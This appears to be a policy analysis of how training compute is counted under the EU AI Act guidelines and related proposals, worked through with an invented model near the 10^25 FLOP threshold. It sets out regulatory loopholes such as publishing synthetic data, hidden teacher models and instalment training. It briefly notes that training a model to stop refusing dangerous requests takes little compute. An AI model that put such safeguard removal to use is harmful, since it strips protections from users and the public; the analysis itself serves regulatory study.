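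Reinforcement learning makes it even harder to separate safety work from other training, because a single update can draw on coding problems, ordinary conversations and harmful requests. In the middle row of the table, the invented model's total is 1.05 × 10^25 FLOP. If its developer classed two fifths of the reinforcement learning as safety work, the total would fall to 9.93 × 10^24 FLOP. An auditor could check which problems the developer used, but would struggle to show that training on them had reduced risk and done nothing else.

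The incentive to skip safety training also looks weak. If that training takes 1% of the total compute, the company can make room for it by shortening pretraining by about 1%, which raises the prediction error by only about 0.05% under Kaplan and colleagues' scaling law. Counting safety training therefore has little effect on the developer's model, whereas with an exemption the developer could stretch the category to cover other work.

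The European Commission has no exemption for safety training, and its requirement to include all direct contributions to parameter updates seems to rule one out. The American state laws don't distinguish fine-tuning by purpose either. The Frontier Model Forum doesn't discuss safety training, but it treats a separately trained safety filter as a different model. A developer can therefore train a filter without adding to the main model's count, but training the main model to refuse the same requests does add to it.

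### Evaluation and red-teaming

The European Commission excludes "purely diagnostic processes" from training compute, such as evaluations and red-teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its weaknesses. Erben and colleagues' criteria also exclude these processes, as long as nobody trains the model on the outputs. Casper and colleagues' exemption would cover tests run only to find dangers, but probably not the routine tests developers use to improve a product.

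A single round of tests takes little compute. *Reuse your FLOPs* estimates success rates from 256 answers per problem. If the invented model's developer did this for 1,000 problems, with 20,000 tokens per answer, it would use about 10^21 FLOP, or 0.01% of pretraining compute. Repeating the test at 100 checkpoints would raise this to about 1%. The exclusion also makes sense because the laws require developers above a threshold to assess risks, and it would be odd if more thorough testing could push a model over that threshold.

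An evaluation and the first half of a reinforcement learning step can be the same computation, since in both the model attempts tasks and a program scores the results. If a developer tests its model on programming tasks, saves the successful attempts and trains on them a month later, the test is no longer purely diagnostic. Under the Commission's rule on discarded samples, the failed attempts should then count as well. The same applies to red-teaming if the developer uses a model to write attacks and then trains its own model to resist them.

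A bill for chip time cannot show which of these happened. The developer would need to record which stored outputs it later used in training and, if it used any from a batch, add the compute for generating the whole batch.

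## Data curation, synthetic data and teacher models

In reinforcement learning, a model produces some of its own training material. For pretraining and fine-tuning, developers often use other models to grade web pages, rewrite them, write new text, or act as teachers whose outputs a student model learns to imitate. The compute for this work can exceed that of the training run, but a narrow count can leave out nearly all of it because the work doesn't directly change the released model's parameters.

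### Filtering and scoring text

Developers collect far more text than they use. Simple programs throw out duplicates, pages in the wrong language and pages that consist mostly of menus. Suppose the developer of the invented model collects 150 trillion tokens and keeps the best tenth, the 15 trillion it trains on. Even if its filters performed 10,000 operations on every token, they would use only 1.5 × 10^18 operations, less than a millionth of the compute for pretraining, so counting them would barely change the total.

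The amounts become larger when a model reads every document and predicts how useful it will be for training. Reading takes a forward pass, so the compute is

C ≈ 2 × S × T

where S is the number of parameters in the scoring model and T is the number of tokens it reads. T covers everything the developer collected, which in this example is ten times the amount it trains on. A scorer with 100 million parameters would use 3 × 10^22 FLOP, or 0.3% of pretraining. One with 7 billion would use 2.1 × 10^24. With fine-tuning but without any work on the data, the invented model's total is 9.09 × 10^24, so a scorer with just over 3 billion parameters would be enough to take it past the European threshold.

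A developer can avoid most of this compute by having a very large model grade a sample of documents, training a small model to predict the grades, and running only the small model on the whole collection. If a model with 500 billion parameters grades a million documents of 1,000 tokens each, it uses 10^21 FLOP, about one-thirtieth of the small model's 3 × 10^22. Epoch AI notes that developers can use models extensively to grade and filter data, but gives no figures for the compute.

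The European Commission does not mention filtering in its annex, but its general rule is to count all compute that contributed to the model's capabilities, and choosing better text does contribute. The exclusion for diagnostic work covers only processes that don't improve the model, so a provider could hardly apply it to a scorer that selects training data. Erben and colleagues say a developer can normally leave out data preprocessing. Casper and colleagues count it, except for filtering that only reduces risks to society, such as removing images of child sexual abuse. A scorer that grades quality and flags illegal material in the same pass would not qualify for that exemption.

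Whether Erben and colleagues count the compute used to select data also depends on which model makes the selection. They count active learning, in which the developer picks data according to how the model in training is currently performing. If the invented model chose the text for the last 5% of its pretraining, processing ten candidates for each one it trained on, the forward passes over the rejected candidates would take 1.35 × 10^24 FLOP and bring the total to 1.04 × 10^25. A separate model with a billion parameters would use only about 1.5 × 10^22 FLOP to make the selection, and Erben and colleagues would leave that out. A developer who wants a low count therefore has a reason to use a separate model, even if the model in training would choose better.

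### Rewriting and generating text

Instead of discarding a poor document, a developer can have a model rewrite it. The model has to read the old version as well as write the new one, which takes

C ≈ 2 × M × (tokens read + tokens written)

where M is the number of parameters in the model that does the rewriting. If a model with 500 billion parameters rewrites a trillion tokens of web text at the same length, it uses 2 × 10^24 FLOP, half of it for reading. The European Commission counts the forward passes "used to generate the data", which naturally includes reading the source. A developer that counted only the tokens written would report half the true figure.

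In other cases the model writes almost everything. Epoch AI gives the example of a model that takes a basic mathematics problem and adds the individual steps of reasoning. To compare the compute for generating text with the compute for pretraining, divide 2 × M × G by 6 × P × D, which gives

generation ÷ pretraining ≈ (M ÷ P) × (G ÷ D) ÷ 3

Here G is the number of tokens generated, and P and D are the numbers of parameters and training tokens of the model trained on them. The ratio is high when a large model generates much of the training text for a small one. In the example from earlier sections, the generator has five times the invented model's parameters and produces one-fifteenth as many tokens as that model trains on, so generation takes one-ninth as much compute as pretraining.

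The best-known case of heavy synthetic data use is phi-4, a small language model from Microsoft. Epoch AI estimates that generating its synthetic data took about 25% as much compute as pretraining, and calls phi-4 a relatively extreme example. The figure can only be an estimate because GPT-4o wrote the text and OpenAI has not published that model's size. The invented model would cross the threshold at a much lower ratio, since its margin is about 10% of pretraining compute. At phi-4's ratio, the invented model's total would be 1.13 × 10^25.

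Developers now use models to generate training environments as well as text. According to Epoch AI, the developers of Kimi K2, a Chinese language model, used models to generate environments that included tool descriptions, tasks and grading rubrics. The Commission's general rule seems to cover this, but its specific rule and worked example concern samples of data. It is unclear what counts as a sample when a model has written the rubric for a task that another model will attempt thousands of times.

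### Samples that the developer throws away

The European Commission counts the compute used to generate rejected samples. In its example, a developer generates 100 samples, trains on the best ten and counts the compute for all 100. This rule can decide whether a model passes the 10^25 FLOP threshold. Suppose a model's other training compute is 9.09 × 10^24 FLOP, and its developer also uses a 50-billion-parameter model to generate 10 trillion tokens of training data, then keeps one trillion. Generating the kept tokens took 10^23 FLOP, which would bring the total to 9.19 × 10^24. Generating all 10 trillion took 10^24 FLOP, so the total under the rule is 1.009 × 10^25.

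Erben and colleagues see the rejected samples as a reason not to count synthetic data at all. One developer may keep the best of ten answers and another the best of a hundred, so two similar training examples can have taken very different amounts of compute. That makes it impossible to work out the compute from the finished dataset. But a developer that generated the data itself can log its generator's input and output tokens, so the objection is much stronger for data that came from somebody else.

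Their main reason for leaving out reusable data is still that it can serve many models. They also point out that it is hard to tell whether a dataset contains synthetic text, let alone which model produced it. The answers in UltraFeedback, a dataset for preference training, came from 17 models, many of them closed, whose developers have not disclosed the compute.

Excluding reusable data would be a coherent rule for a new law, but it is hard to reconcile with the EU AI Act because recital 111 names synthetic data generation, as proponents of the exclusion concede. The Commission could leave out some synthetic data on practical grounds, but excluding all reusable data would make those words nearly meaningless. The American state laws do not mention synthetic data, and President Biden's executive order did not count it either, according to Epoch AI, which also leaves it out of its own published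 estimates. A regulator who checks a European notification against those estimates should therefore expect the notified compute to be higher for any model that relied heavily on generated text.

### Publishing the data or buying it

The European Commission makes one large exception, for publicly accessible synthetic data. A provider need not count the compute used to generate it, because it may be impossible to tell apart from other data on the internet. The April 2025 draft from the Commission's AI Office, *Targeted consultation in preparation of the Commission guidelines*, had no such exception. *EU Commission* (2025), a comparison of the two texts by the law firm Orrick, lists the exception among the clarifications in the final version.

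The reason for the exception is sound when a developer has collected web pages that strangers wrote with the help of chatbots. It doesn't fit data that the developer generated itself, since the developer knows exactly which text that is, but the exception isn't limited to other people's data. If the company behind the invented model puts its trillion synthetic tokens online, the model's total falls from 1.009 × 10^25 to 9.09 × 10^24, back below the threshold, even though the model hasn't changed.

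The guidelines don't specify whether the data must be public before training starts, how long it must stay public, or whether the company may charge for it. It is also unclear whether the compute used to generate rejected samples counts when the company publishes only the text it kept. By the Commission's reasoning, the rejected samples were necessary to create the published ones, so that compute would seem to be excluded too.

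Casper and colleagues also exempt openly available resources, because anyone can start from them at no cost and because records of where they came from are often poor. A developer could exploit this exemption by releasing its own half-finished components, so they suggest that regulators might still count anything the developer released shortly before it began work on the model, for example within the previous six months.

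A firm that buys a dataset privately from another firm has to count the compute that the seller used, including for samples the buyer never received, because the dataset is not publicly accessible. The seller may regard that figure as a trade secret. In the draft guidelines, the AI Office recognised that a buyer may not know how many samples the seller rejected, and proposed to accept reasonable estimates if the buyer documented its method. The final guidelines drop that passage and rely on the general margin of 30%. That margin applies to the whole total, so the buyer can be badly wrong about the data and still comply. Leaving out all 10^24 FLOP would make the invented model's total only about 10% too low, but a buyer that knew the text was synthetic would struggle to justify zero as its best judgement.

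The table shows the invented model's total in four situations, assuming that the generator was a free, openly available model trained by another company and that generating the text took 10^24 FLOP.

| Where the synthetic text comes from | European Commission | Erben and colleagues | Casper and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer generates it and keeps it private | 1.009 × 10^25 | 9.09 × 10^24 | 1.009 × 10^25 |
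| The developer generates it and publishes it | 9.09 × 10^24 | 9.09 × 10^24 | 1.009 × 10^25, unless it came out well before work on the model began |
| The developer buys it from another firm | 1.009 × 10^25 | 9.09 × 10^24 | 1.009 × 10^25 |
| The developer downloads a free public dataset | 9.09 × 10^24 | 9.09 × 10^24 | 9.09 × 10^24 |

Erben and colleagues argue that a rule should not distinguish between companies that generate data in-house and companies that acquire it. Their rule is the only one of the three that gives the same total in every row, but it also lets a developer do any amount of work on its data without raising its total.

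A company that publishes its data to stay below the threshold also gives that data to its competitors. A company that depends on having better data than its rivals will probably prefer to notify the Commission. A company that releases everything anyway, or whose data suits only its own models, may lose almost nothing by publishing. The Commission could close most of this loophole by limiting the exception to data that the provider and its partners did not generate. The compute a company used to generate published data would then count toward its total, even though the data helps everyone, but this would matter only for models close to the threshold, and companies would keep all their other reasons to share data.

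### The three computations in distillation

Epoch AI separates three uses of compute in distillation:

1. Training the teacher takes about six operations per parameter of the teacher for each token it learns from.
2. Running the teacher to produce outputs takes two operations per parameter of the teacher for each token.
3. Training the student on those outputs takes six operations per parameter of the student for each token.

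The teacher can write text, such as worked answers, which is synthetic data from a stronger model. Or it can read existing text and give its probabilities, at every position, for all the tokens that might come next. These probabilities, called soft labels, carry more information than the text alone because the student learns how plausible each possible continuation was.

The form greatly affects the amount of computation. Suppose the invented model is the student and the 500-billion-parameter model from the earlier example, whose training took 3 × 10^25 FLOP, is the teacher. Supplying soft labels for all 15 trillion training tokens takes the teacher 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP, which is more than the student's own training, as it is whenever the teacher has over three times as many parameters as the student. If the teacher instead writes a million answers of 10,000 tokens each for fine-tuning, it needs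 only 10^22 FLOP.

| What the teacher provides | Student's training only | With the teacher's forward passes | With the teacher's training as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soft labels for 15 trillion tokens | 9.09 × 10^24 | 2.41 × 10^25 | 5.41 × 10^25 |
| A million written answers | 9.09 × 10^24 | 9.10 × 10^24 | 3.91 × 10^25 |

The European Commission excludes compute used to train "parent model(s) used in distillation" but does not exclude compute used to run them. The parent's forward passes contribute to the student's capabilities and produce data that it trains on, so the middle column gives the best reading of the guidelines. A company that distils with soft labels throughout pretraining therefore gains nothing from the exclusion in this example, because the student is far above the threshold anyway. A company that trains its student on a modest number of answers written by the teacher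 can leave out almost all the compute used to build the teacher.

For a frozen teacher, Erben and colleagues also count only the forward passes, and only when these produce soft labels. They count nothing if the same teacher generates reusable text. But a language model calculates its probabilities for the next token before it generates one, so the same forward pass produces both. A developer therefore has to count the pass if it saves the probabilities, but not if it saves only the text. Soft labels also do not always meet Erben and colleagues' test of depending on the state of the model in training. A frozen teacher that processes a fixed collection of text gives the same probabilities for every student, so the company can store and reuse them. Erben and colleagues acknowledge in their annex that distillation is an open problem.

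The same computation can also both train the teacher and generate data for the student. Epoch AI reports that Meta distilled its small and medium Llama 4 models from a larger one called Behemoth, and that it "codistilled" one of them, Llama 4 Maverick. In codistillation, the student learns while the teacher is still training, so a forward pass that helps train the teacher can also supply the student's soft labels. A developer could describe that pass as training a parent model, which the Commission excludes, or as generating data, which it includes. For the invented model, that choice could add 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP to the total or leave it out.

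### Conflicting readings of the European rule

Two published accounts disagree with this reading of the European rules. Casper and colleagues, writing before the final guidelines appeared, credited the Commission's draft with counting teacher models. The law firm DLA Piper wrote after they appeared that distilled and quantised versions of a model must take into account the compute used for the original. (Quantising a model means storing its parameters with fewer bits so that it runs more cheaply.)

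The draft did not mention teachers or distillation. The AI Office proposed to count activities that were part of a model's training or "directly feeding into" it, and gave synthetic data generation as the example. A teacher's outputs feed directly into the student's training, but the teacher's own training does so only indirectly. The draft also excluded research and other activities that come before the student's large pretraining run, which is when a company would normally train the teacher. Casper and colleagues' reading was therefore possible but not the most natural one, and the final text explicitly rules it out.

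DLA Piper is right about quantisation. A quantised model keeps the original's parameters in a coarser form, and the European Commission counts the compute used to train any parameters that a developer reuses from an existing model. The same applies to a student built from some of the teacher's layers, but not to one that starts from random values and only imitates the teacher's outputs. DLA Piper's claim concerns the lower threshold of 10^23 FLOP, where the Commission's narrow test covers only compute used to update the model's own parameters. Training a separate teacher updates the teacher's parameters, so the claim fails under that test too.

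The firm may have had in mind another passage, on a model's lifecycle. There the European Commission names distillation, quantisation and merging as techniques that make it difficult to say where one model ends, and it treats everything a provider develops "downstream" of a large pretraining run as the same model. If a company distils its own flagship into a smaller version, one could argue that the smaller version is part of the flagship's lifecycle and shares its duties, regardless of its own compute total. But the Commission says a lifecycle begins with a large pretraining run, and a student that learns from trillions of tokens has had one of its own. The guidelines therefore explain how to count the teacher's training but leave open whether a provider's teacher and student are two models.

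### DeepSeek's V3 and R1

The example that Casper and colleagues use to show the size of the loophole, in which DeepSeek's V3 learned partly from R1, is less clear than it looks. It suggests a big teacher and a cheap student. But DeepSeek built R1 from V3's own base model, the version that comes out of pretraining. The work went in a loop:

1. DeepSeek pretrained the base model.
2. It trained a copy further with reinforcement learning, so that the copy became better at reasoning.
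3. It used outputs from that reasoning model in the later training of the V3 that it released.

DeepSeek described V3 in 2024 and R1 in 2025, so the teacher must have been an R1 model that the company had not yet documented.

Most of the compute used to make the teacher therefore also went into the student, and V3's total already includes it. Adding the two models' full totals would count the pretraining twice. If pretraining took 100 units and improving the teacher took a fifth as much, as Epoch AI estimates for R1-Zero, the two models together used about 120 units, but adding their full totals would give 220. A narrow count would leave out the 20 units used to improve the teacher, about a sixth of the 120.

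So Casper and colleagues are right that the published budget covers only part of the work, but the case does not show a company hiding a teacher several times larger than the student. A sixth can still matter near a threshold. If the invented model had learned from an improved copy of itself, and improving that copy had taken 20% of the model's pretraining compute, including that work would raise the model's total from 9.09 × 10^24 to 1.09 × 10^25.

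The European rules are also unclear about such a loop. Both versions come from the same provider and the same pretraining run, so the European Commission would treat them as one model, and it wants every update to that model's parameters included in the total. But it excludes the training of a parent "whether or not the parent model coincides with the concerned model", which seems to describe this case. The exclusion is the more specific rule, so a provider could reasonably leave out the copy's reinforcement learning and count the forward passes that produced the answers. The Commission could settle the question by adding a sentence on models that teach earlier versions of themselves.

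### Whether distillation is a way round the threshold

Distillation can produce a good model with little compute of its own. Epoch AI cites DistilBERT, an early distilled language model, which kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities with 40% fewer parameters and 3% of the compute. If that ratio held for current models, a student of the teacher trained with 3 × 10^25 FLOP would need only 9 × 10^23. But DistilBERT is tiny by present standards, and one early result is weak evidence of how well a student can match its teacher on the difficult tasks that worry regulators. Distillation alone is also not evidence of evasion, because companies have a strong commercial reason to make smaller models, which are faster and cheaper to run.

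The simple remedy of adding the teacher's training compute to every student's total works poorly when a teacher has many students. For example, the teacher with 3 × 10^25 FLOP might also help to train a model with one billion parameters on a trillion tokens. The small model's own training takes 6 × 10^21 FLOP, which is below even the Commission's lower threshold of 10^23, but with the teacher's compute included it would count as a model with systemic risk. Dividing the teacher's compute among its students would avoid that result but bring back the problem with dividing shared datasets.

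When a teacher model belongs to another company, the student's developer seldom knows how much compute went into it. Casper and colleagues want developers to count the compute they incur through purchases and partnerships, estimating it from the market price of compute. This works for the teacher's forward passes, because the price of access has to cover them, but it works badly for the teacher's training, because the owner spreads that cost over all its customers. If developers counted only teachers they had trained themselves, a company that built its own would report several times as much compute as a rival that rented an equally good one, even if their students were identical.

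There is also less need to count the teacher's compute if the teacher is above the threshold and on the European market, because its provider then has to assess its risks and protect it against theft. But that assessment covers the teacher as the provider offers it, with any safeguards, while another company may release the student for anyone to download and alter. Still, a regulator that knows the teacher has a good idea of the upper limit of what its students are likely to be able to do.

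None of this helps if the company never releases the teacher, because the European duties may then not apply to it. The AI Act's definition of a general-purpose model also leaves out models used for research and development before they reach the market. A company could train a teacher with 10^26 FLOP, keep it internal, and sell a student trained with 9 × 10^24 FLOP. It might not have to tell the Commission about either model, even though the teacher would be very capable and someone could steal it or the company's own staff could misuse it.

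The Commission has some arguments for applying the duties to the teacher model. The AI Office quotes recital 97 of the Act, under which the duties do not apply to a company's own model in "purely internal processes that are not essential for providing a product or a service". A teacher seems essential if the company could not have made its product without it. But this sentence of the recital limits the duties, and it is a stretch to infer from it that a model is on the market when nobody outside the company can use it. Orrick points out that the AI Office had promised to clarify what providers must do during development, before a model reaches the market, and that the final guidelines contain no significant explanation. The Commission can also designate the student model if it matches the most advanced models, but the Commission has to notice this first, and by then the student is probably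 in use.

A rule for this case could be much narrower than one that counts every teacher. The Commission could require a provider to count the compute used to train a teacher it built itself, unless it has already notified the Commission of that teacher as a separate model. A company could then distil any number of small models from a released and regulated flagship without adding the flagship's compute to their totals, but it would have to either declare a hidden teacher or count it. The billion-parameter student of a hidden teacher would exceed the threshold. Its provider could use the existing procedure to show that the student is far behind the most advanced models, but would have to tell the Commission about the teacher in the process.

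## Starting from an existing model

In distillation, a new model learns from another model's outputs. A company can also continue training an existing model's parameters, either by downloading an open model or by returning to one of its own. The earlier training, often done by another company, then accounts for most of the compute behind the result.

The European Commission tells providers to include the compute used to train the original model in the new model's total. This rule alone would make anyone who fine-tuned Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which took 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, responsible for a model with systemic risk. The Commission therefore has a second rule that determines whether a company that changes someone else's model takes on any duties.

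### The one-third rule

The Commission calls such a company a downstream modifier. It becomes the provider of the modified model only if its changes significantly affect the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission uses compute as an indicator of this. The modifier normally becomes a provider if the modification took more than a third as much compute as training the original model.

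The Commission chose a relative limit because training a larger model on the same text takes more compute. With ordinary further training, the number of parameters cancels out. If the original developer trained a model with P parameters on D tokens, it used 6PD operations. A modifier that trains the model on T more tokens uses 6PT, which is more than a third of 6PD when T is more than a third of D.

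Suppose the invented model, whose training compute totals 9.09 × 10^24 FLOP, is released for download by its developer. One company trains it on another 4 trillion tokens of program code. This takes 2.4 × 10^24 FLOP, or 26% of the original compute. That is below the one-third threshold of 3.03 × 10^24 FLOP, so the company does not become a provider. A second company uses 6 trillion tokens, which takes 3.6 × 10^24 FLOP, or 40%, so it becomes a provider.

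The second company's basic duties cover only its own changes. It has to document them, summarise the data it added and have a copyright policy for that data. But it also has to compare its model's total training compute, including the original training, with the threshold of 10^25. The total is 1.27 × 10^25, so the presumption of systemic risk should apply. The guidelines don't discuss this case. They say only that a modifier who becomes the provider of a model that already had systemic risk takes on the full set of duties.

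The first company's model is also above the threshold, at 1.15 × 10^25, but apparently nobody has to notify the Commission. The company is not a provider, and the original developer's own model is still at 9.09 × 10^24. The original developer would have had to notify if it had done the extra training itself or paid a contractor to do it. This gap exists for original models between 7.5 × 10^24 and 10^25. Below that range, any modification that takes the total past the threshold is also more than a third of the original.

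Both sides of the comparison are estimates. If each is accurate only to within 30%, the first company's 26% could be anywhere from 14% to 49%. The comparison also depends on which of the Commission's two tests applies. For an original model without systemic risk, only compute that directly contributes to parameter updates counts, so a modifier could use any amount of compute to generate synthetic data without getting closer to the one-third threshold. For an original model with systemic risk, the wider test applies, and the compute used to generate that data also counts if the data is not public.

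### Unknown originals and the earlier draft

Many developers don't publish their training compute. If a modifier can't be expected to know the figure and can't estimate it, the Commission substitutes a fixed limit. This is a third of 10^25 FLOP if the original model has systemic risk and a third of 10^23 FLOP if it doesn't.

The draft guidelines of April 2025 used fixed limits for everyone. As Mason Hayes & Curran's *EU Commission Consultation on Draft General-Purpose AI Model Guidelines* (2025) explains, a modifier would have become a provider above about 3 × 10^21 FLOP, a third of the 10^22 that the draft used to identify general-purpose models. For originals with systemic risk, the limit was about 3 × 10^24. The table shows how much compute a modifier could use before becoming a provider:

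| Original model | Draft | Final rule, original's compute known | Final rule, original's compute unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| A small model, 3 × 10^23 | 3 × 10^21 | 10^23 | 3.3 × 10^22 |
| The invented model, 9.09 × 10^24 | 3 × 10^21 | 3.03 × 10^24 | 3.3 × 10^22 |
| Llama 3.1 405B, 3.8 × 10^25 | 3 × 10^24 | 1.27 × 10^25 | 3.3 × 10^24 |

The final rule is much more lenient than the draft, especially for large models. A company could train Llama 3.1 405B with another 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP without becoming a provider, although a new model trained with that much compute would exceed the threshold.

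In every row, the limit is stricter when the original model's compute is unknown. For the invented model, it is about 90 times lower. Modifiers therefore have good reason to estimate the original's compute, which is easy if its developer has published the numbers of parameters and tokens and harder if the developer keeps them secret.

The draft guidelines also covered the gap described above. According to Mason Hayes & Curran, a modifier could have taken on the systemic-risk duties if it knew, or could reasonably be expected to know, that the original and added compute together exceeded 10^25. The company that added 2.4 × 10^24 to the hypothetical model would have met that test. The final guidelines omit the test, and the Commission could close the gap by restoring it.

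### Large changes below a third

The Commission expects a modification above the limit to change a model significantly, and says few modifications currently reach it. Cursor's coding model probably does, because the company's figures imply that further training took nearly six times as much compute as training the base model.

Smaller modifications can matter as well. Reinforcement learning made DeepSeek's R1-Zero far better at mathematics, though Epoch AI estimates that it took only a fifth as much compute as pretraining. A company that did the same to somebody else's model would stay well below the one-third threshold. Training a model to stop refusing dangerous requests takes far less compute. The Commission could still decide that such a change was significant, since the threshold is only an indicator, but a modifier can't tell in advance which changes would count.

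The guidelines refer to "the modification" and don't explain how to treat several in a row. Suppose a company trains the invented model with 2 × 10^24 FLOP in spring and the same amount in autumn. Each round uses 22% of the original model's training compute, for a total of 44%. The sensible reading is that the company adds the rounds together, because what matters is how much it has changed the original model overall. Otherwise it could avoid the rule by stopping halfway and calling the rest a second modification.

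Adding up the rounds is harder to justify when they come from different companies. If three companies in turn each add 30% to the compute of the model they receive, the last version has taken 2.0 × 10^25 FLOP, more than twice as much as the original, and none of the three is a provider. The Commission could have each company measure from the last version that had a provider. The second company would then become a provider, since the additions would total 69% by that point. But it would be responsible partly for training that another company did, and might know little about that training.

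### The American rules

Like the European draft, California's vetoed SB 1047 set a fixed threshold for fine-tuning, at 3 × 10^25 operations, or 30% of its main threshold. A company modifying a model trained with 5 × 10^26 operations would have reached that threshold after adding 6% more compute, compared with 33% under the European rule. Casper and colleagues see why regulators might want a secondary threshold, since modest further training can substantially change a highly capable model, but they make no recommendation on it.

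The state laws that have passed contain no such number, and they don't specify whether the original training run counts toward a fine-tuned model's compute when another company performed it. If it does, a start-up that uses 10^20 operations to fine-tune an open model trained with 1.2 × 10^26 operations has made a frontier model under those laws.

California's law probably still doesn't apply to the start-up, because it covers developers that have used, or intend to use, more than 10^26 operations, and the start-up has used hardly any. But on that reading, if one company trained a model with 9 × 10^25 operations and another company added the same amount, neither would be covered, even though the resulting model would have taken 1.8 × 10^26. A court or the legislature will have to choose between a rule that covers too many small companies and one that misses some large models.

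### Free models and a developer's own releases

Casper and colleagues' proposed exemption for freely available resources covers models as well as data. Under it, the company that added 2.4 × 10^24 FLOP to the invented model would count only those FLOP. The European Commission makes an exception for public synthetic data but not for public model parameters.

Without a further condition, the exemption would let a developer build a large model in instalments:

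1. It pretrains a base model with 9 × 10^24 FLOP and releases it for anyone to download.
2. It starts a "new" model from the released parameters and trains it with another 9 × 10^24.
3. It reports 9 × 10^24 for a model that took 1.8 × 10^25.

The company could then release that model and start again. To prevent this, Casper and colleagues suggest counting a developer's own releases from the six months or so before work on the new model began. The company could wait out that period, but at the fourfold yearly growth that Heim and Koessler describe, the compute in the largest runs doubles in six months. A company at the frontier would lose a lot by waiting, and it would also have given its base model to every competitor. The delay would do less to deter a company that is content to stay a little behind.

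Two companies might also take turns, each building on the other's public releases. Casper and colleagues count formal partners as a single developer, which prevents this only if the companies have a formal agreement. The European rules avoid the instalment problem when one company does all the work, because everything a provider does to its model after the large pretraining run counts as part of the same model, even if it releases a version in between.

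The exemption is harder to defend when the free model is above the threshold. A company that used 5 × 10^24 FLOP to train Llama 3.1 405B further would report only that amount, even though the resulting model took 4.3 × 10^25 FLOP in total and might be more capable than anything freely available. SB 1047's secondary threshold was meant for cases like this.

### Merging models

Developers can combine models by averaging their parameters. This takes almost no computation, so nearly all the compute behind a merged model went into training its components. The European Commission counts the compute used to train all the parameters that go into the merger. It doesn't specify how to count training that the components share.

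Erben and colleagues do. They distinguish two kinds of merging:

- In checkpoint averaging, the developer averages several saved copies from one training run. Each copy continues from the one before, so the total is simply that of the run.
- In a "model soup", the developer averages models trained on different data, which often start from the same base. The base counts once, and the separate training of each model is added to it.

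Suppose a base model took 6 × 10^24 FLOP to train, and a company trains one copy for coding and another for medicine, using a further 3 × 10^24 on each. Each copy then has a total of 9 × 10^24. If the company merges the copies, the merged model's total is 1.2 × 10^25, which is the number of operations the chips performed. Adding the two copies' totals would give 1.8 × 10^25, because it counts the base twice. Counting the base once is also the natural reading of the Commission's rule. Erben and colleagues warn that even the lower figure may overstate the merged model's capability, because merging brings diminishing returns.

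The Frontier Model Forum's rule gives companies a reason to select models instead of merging them. If the developer of the invented model finishes its pretraining in ten ways and releases the best result, the rule leaves out the nine discarded endings, and the total is 9.09 × 10^24. Averaging all ten results takes the same amount of computation, but every ending then counts and the total rises to 1.07 × 10^25.

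Merging other companies' models creates another gap in the European rules, because a modifier's status depends on how much compute it adds. If an outsider downloads the coding and medical models and averages them, the result has taken 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP, but the outsider has added almost no compute and so stays far below the one-third mark. The merged model could then be above the threshold without having a provider.

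### Building one model out of several

A developer can also use existing models, or parts of them, as the experts in a mixture-of-experts model. Erben and colleagues ask whether combining ten models of 10^25 FLOP each would count as a model of 10^26 FLOP. They recommend counting only the largest component's compute, which is 10^25 FLOP here, because they think such a model mostly uses abilities its components already have.

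Under the Commission's rule on existing parameters, the total is the sum of the ten experts' training compute, 10^26. The Frontier Model Forum also counts all the compute if the developer trains the combined model further, as it normally would to make the experts work together. If the ten experts all began as copies of one model, there is much less to disagree about, because the shared training counts only once.

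Erben and colleagues count only the largest component when a developer keeps specialised models as experts, which is hard to reconcile with the rest of their study. They add up the separate training when a developer averages specialised models or joins an image model to a language model. Keeping the models as experts preserves more of what each has learnt than averaging does, so it seems odd to count less training for it.

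They recognise that a developer could hide compute by combining one large model with many slightly smaller ones. Five expert models trained with 9 × 10^24 FLOP each would stay below the European threshold, although together they took 4.5 × 10^25 FLOP. They see no evidence yet that this would become common or save compute, and they think regulators could switch to counting the sum if it did. But regulators would have trouble finding such evidence if developers reported only the largest component. The sum is the better default in Europe, where a provider that thinks the sum overstates its model's abilities can present evidence to the Commission.

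### Variants and successive updates

Developers can answer most questions about related models more easily if they record which training runs produced each model's parameters. A released model's total then includes every run that led from random starting values to its final parameters, with each run counted once. The totals for a chat version and a coding version both include the shared pretraining, but neither includes the other's fine-tuning. A merged model's total includes the runs behind all the models merged into it, and an updated model's total is the previous version's total plus the compute used for the update.

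The family tree also helps with fine-tuning services, where customers train a model through the developer's website without receiving the parameters. The Commission decides case by case who has modified the model, and says control over the parameters may be an important factor. If the developer counts as the modifier, summing the training of ten thousand customers at 10^20 FLOP each would add 10^24 FLOP to the invented model and take it past the threshold. But each version contains at most one customer's training, so under the family tree method each stays at about 9.09 × 10^24 FLOP.

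Even if a developer totals its compute correctly, it may have dozens of variants above a threshold. The Frontier Model Forum's proposal to report only the best one every six months or so would save much repetitive work, but the variant with the best overall results is not necessarily the most dangerous. A version trained on virology might do worse than the main chat model on most tests and still be the one a regulator would want to know about. The Forum accepts that variants can have "qualitatively different capabilities", but lets developers decide whether to report any others.

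The European AI Office's draft guidelines proposed that a provider's updates to its own model would create a distinct model if they used more than a third of the compute threshold for the relevant class, or about 3 × 10^24 FLOP for models with systemic risk. Each distinct model would have needed its own risk assessment. Under the final guidelines, a provider's updates never create a new model, however large they are, but the provider must keep assessing the risks throughout the model's life.

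Providers have until 2 August 2027 to bring models released before 2 August 2025 into line with the Act, and the Commission applies this deadline to a model's entire lifecycle. A company therefore appears to keep the extra time if it continues updating an old model rather than starting again with a new pretraining run.

A company just below the threshold has the opposite incentive, because the earlier compute stays in the total for as long as the company builds on the same parameters. Adding 2 × 10^24 FLOP to the invented model would bring its total to 1.11 × 10^25. The company could instead stay below the threshold by training a new model from random values with 9.9 × 10^24 FLOP, nearly five times as much computation. At Heim and Koessler's figure of $7 million for 10^25 FLOP, the difference is about $5.5 million, which some companies might think worth paying to avoid the duties.

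## Scaffolding, tools and computation at the time of use

A company just below a threshold can also improve its product without further training, by writing better scaffolding around the model or letting the model do more computation for each request. Neither changes the model's parameters, and much of the computation happens after release, so most of the guidance leaves both out of the count.

Building and tuning a scaffold before release usually takes little compute, though the finished system may contain other models, each with its own training run. Use after release can eventually take more compute than all the training did.

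### Building and tuning the scaffold

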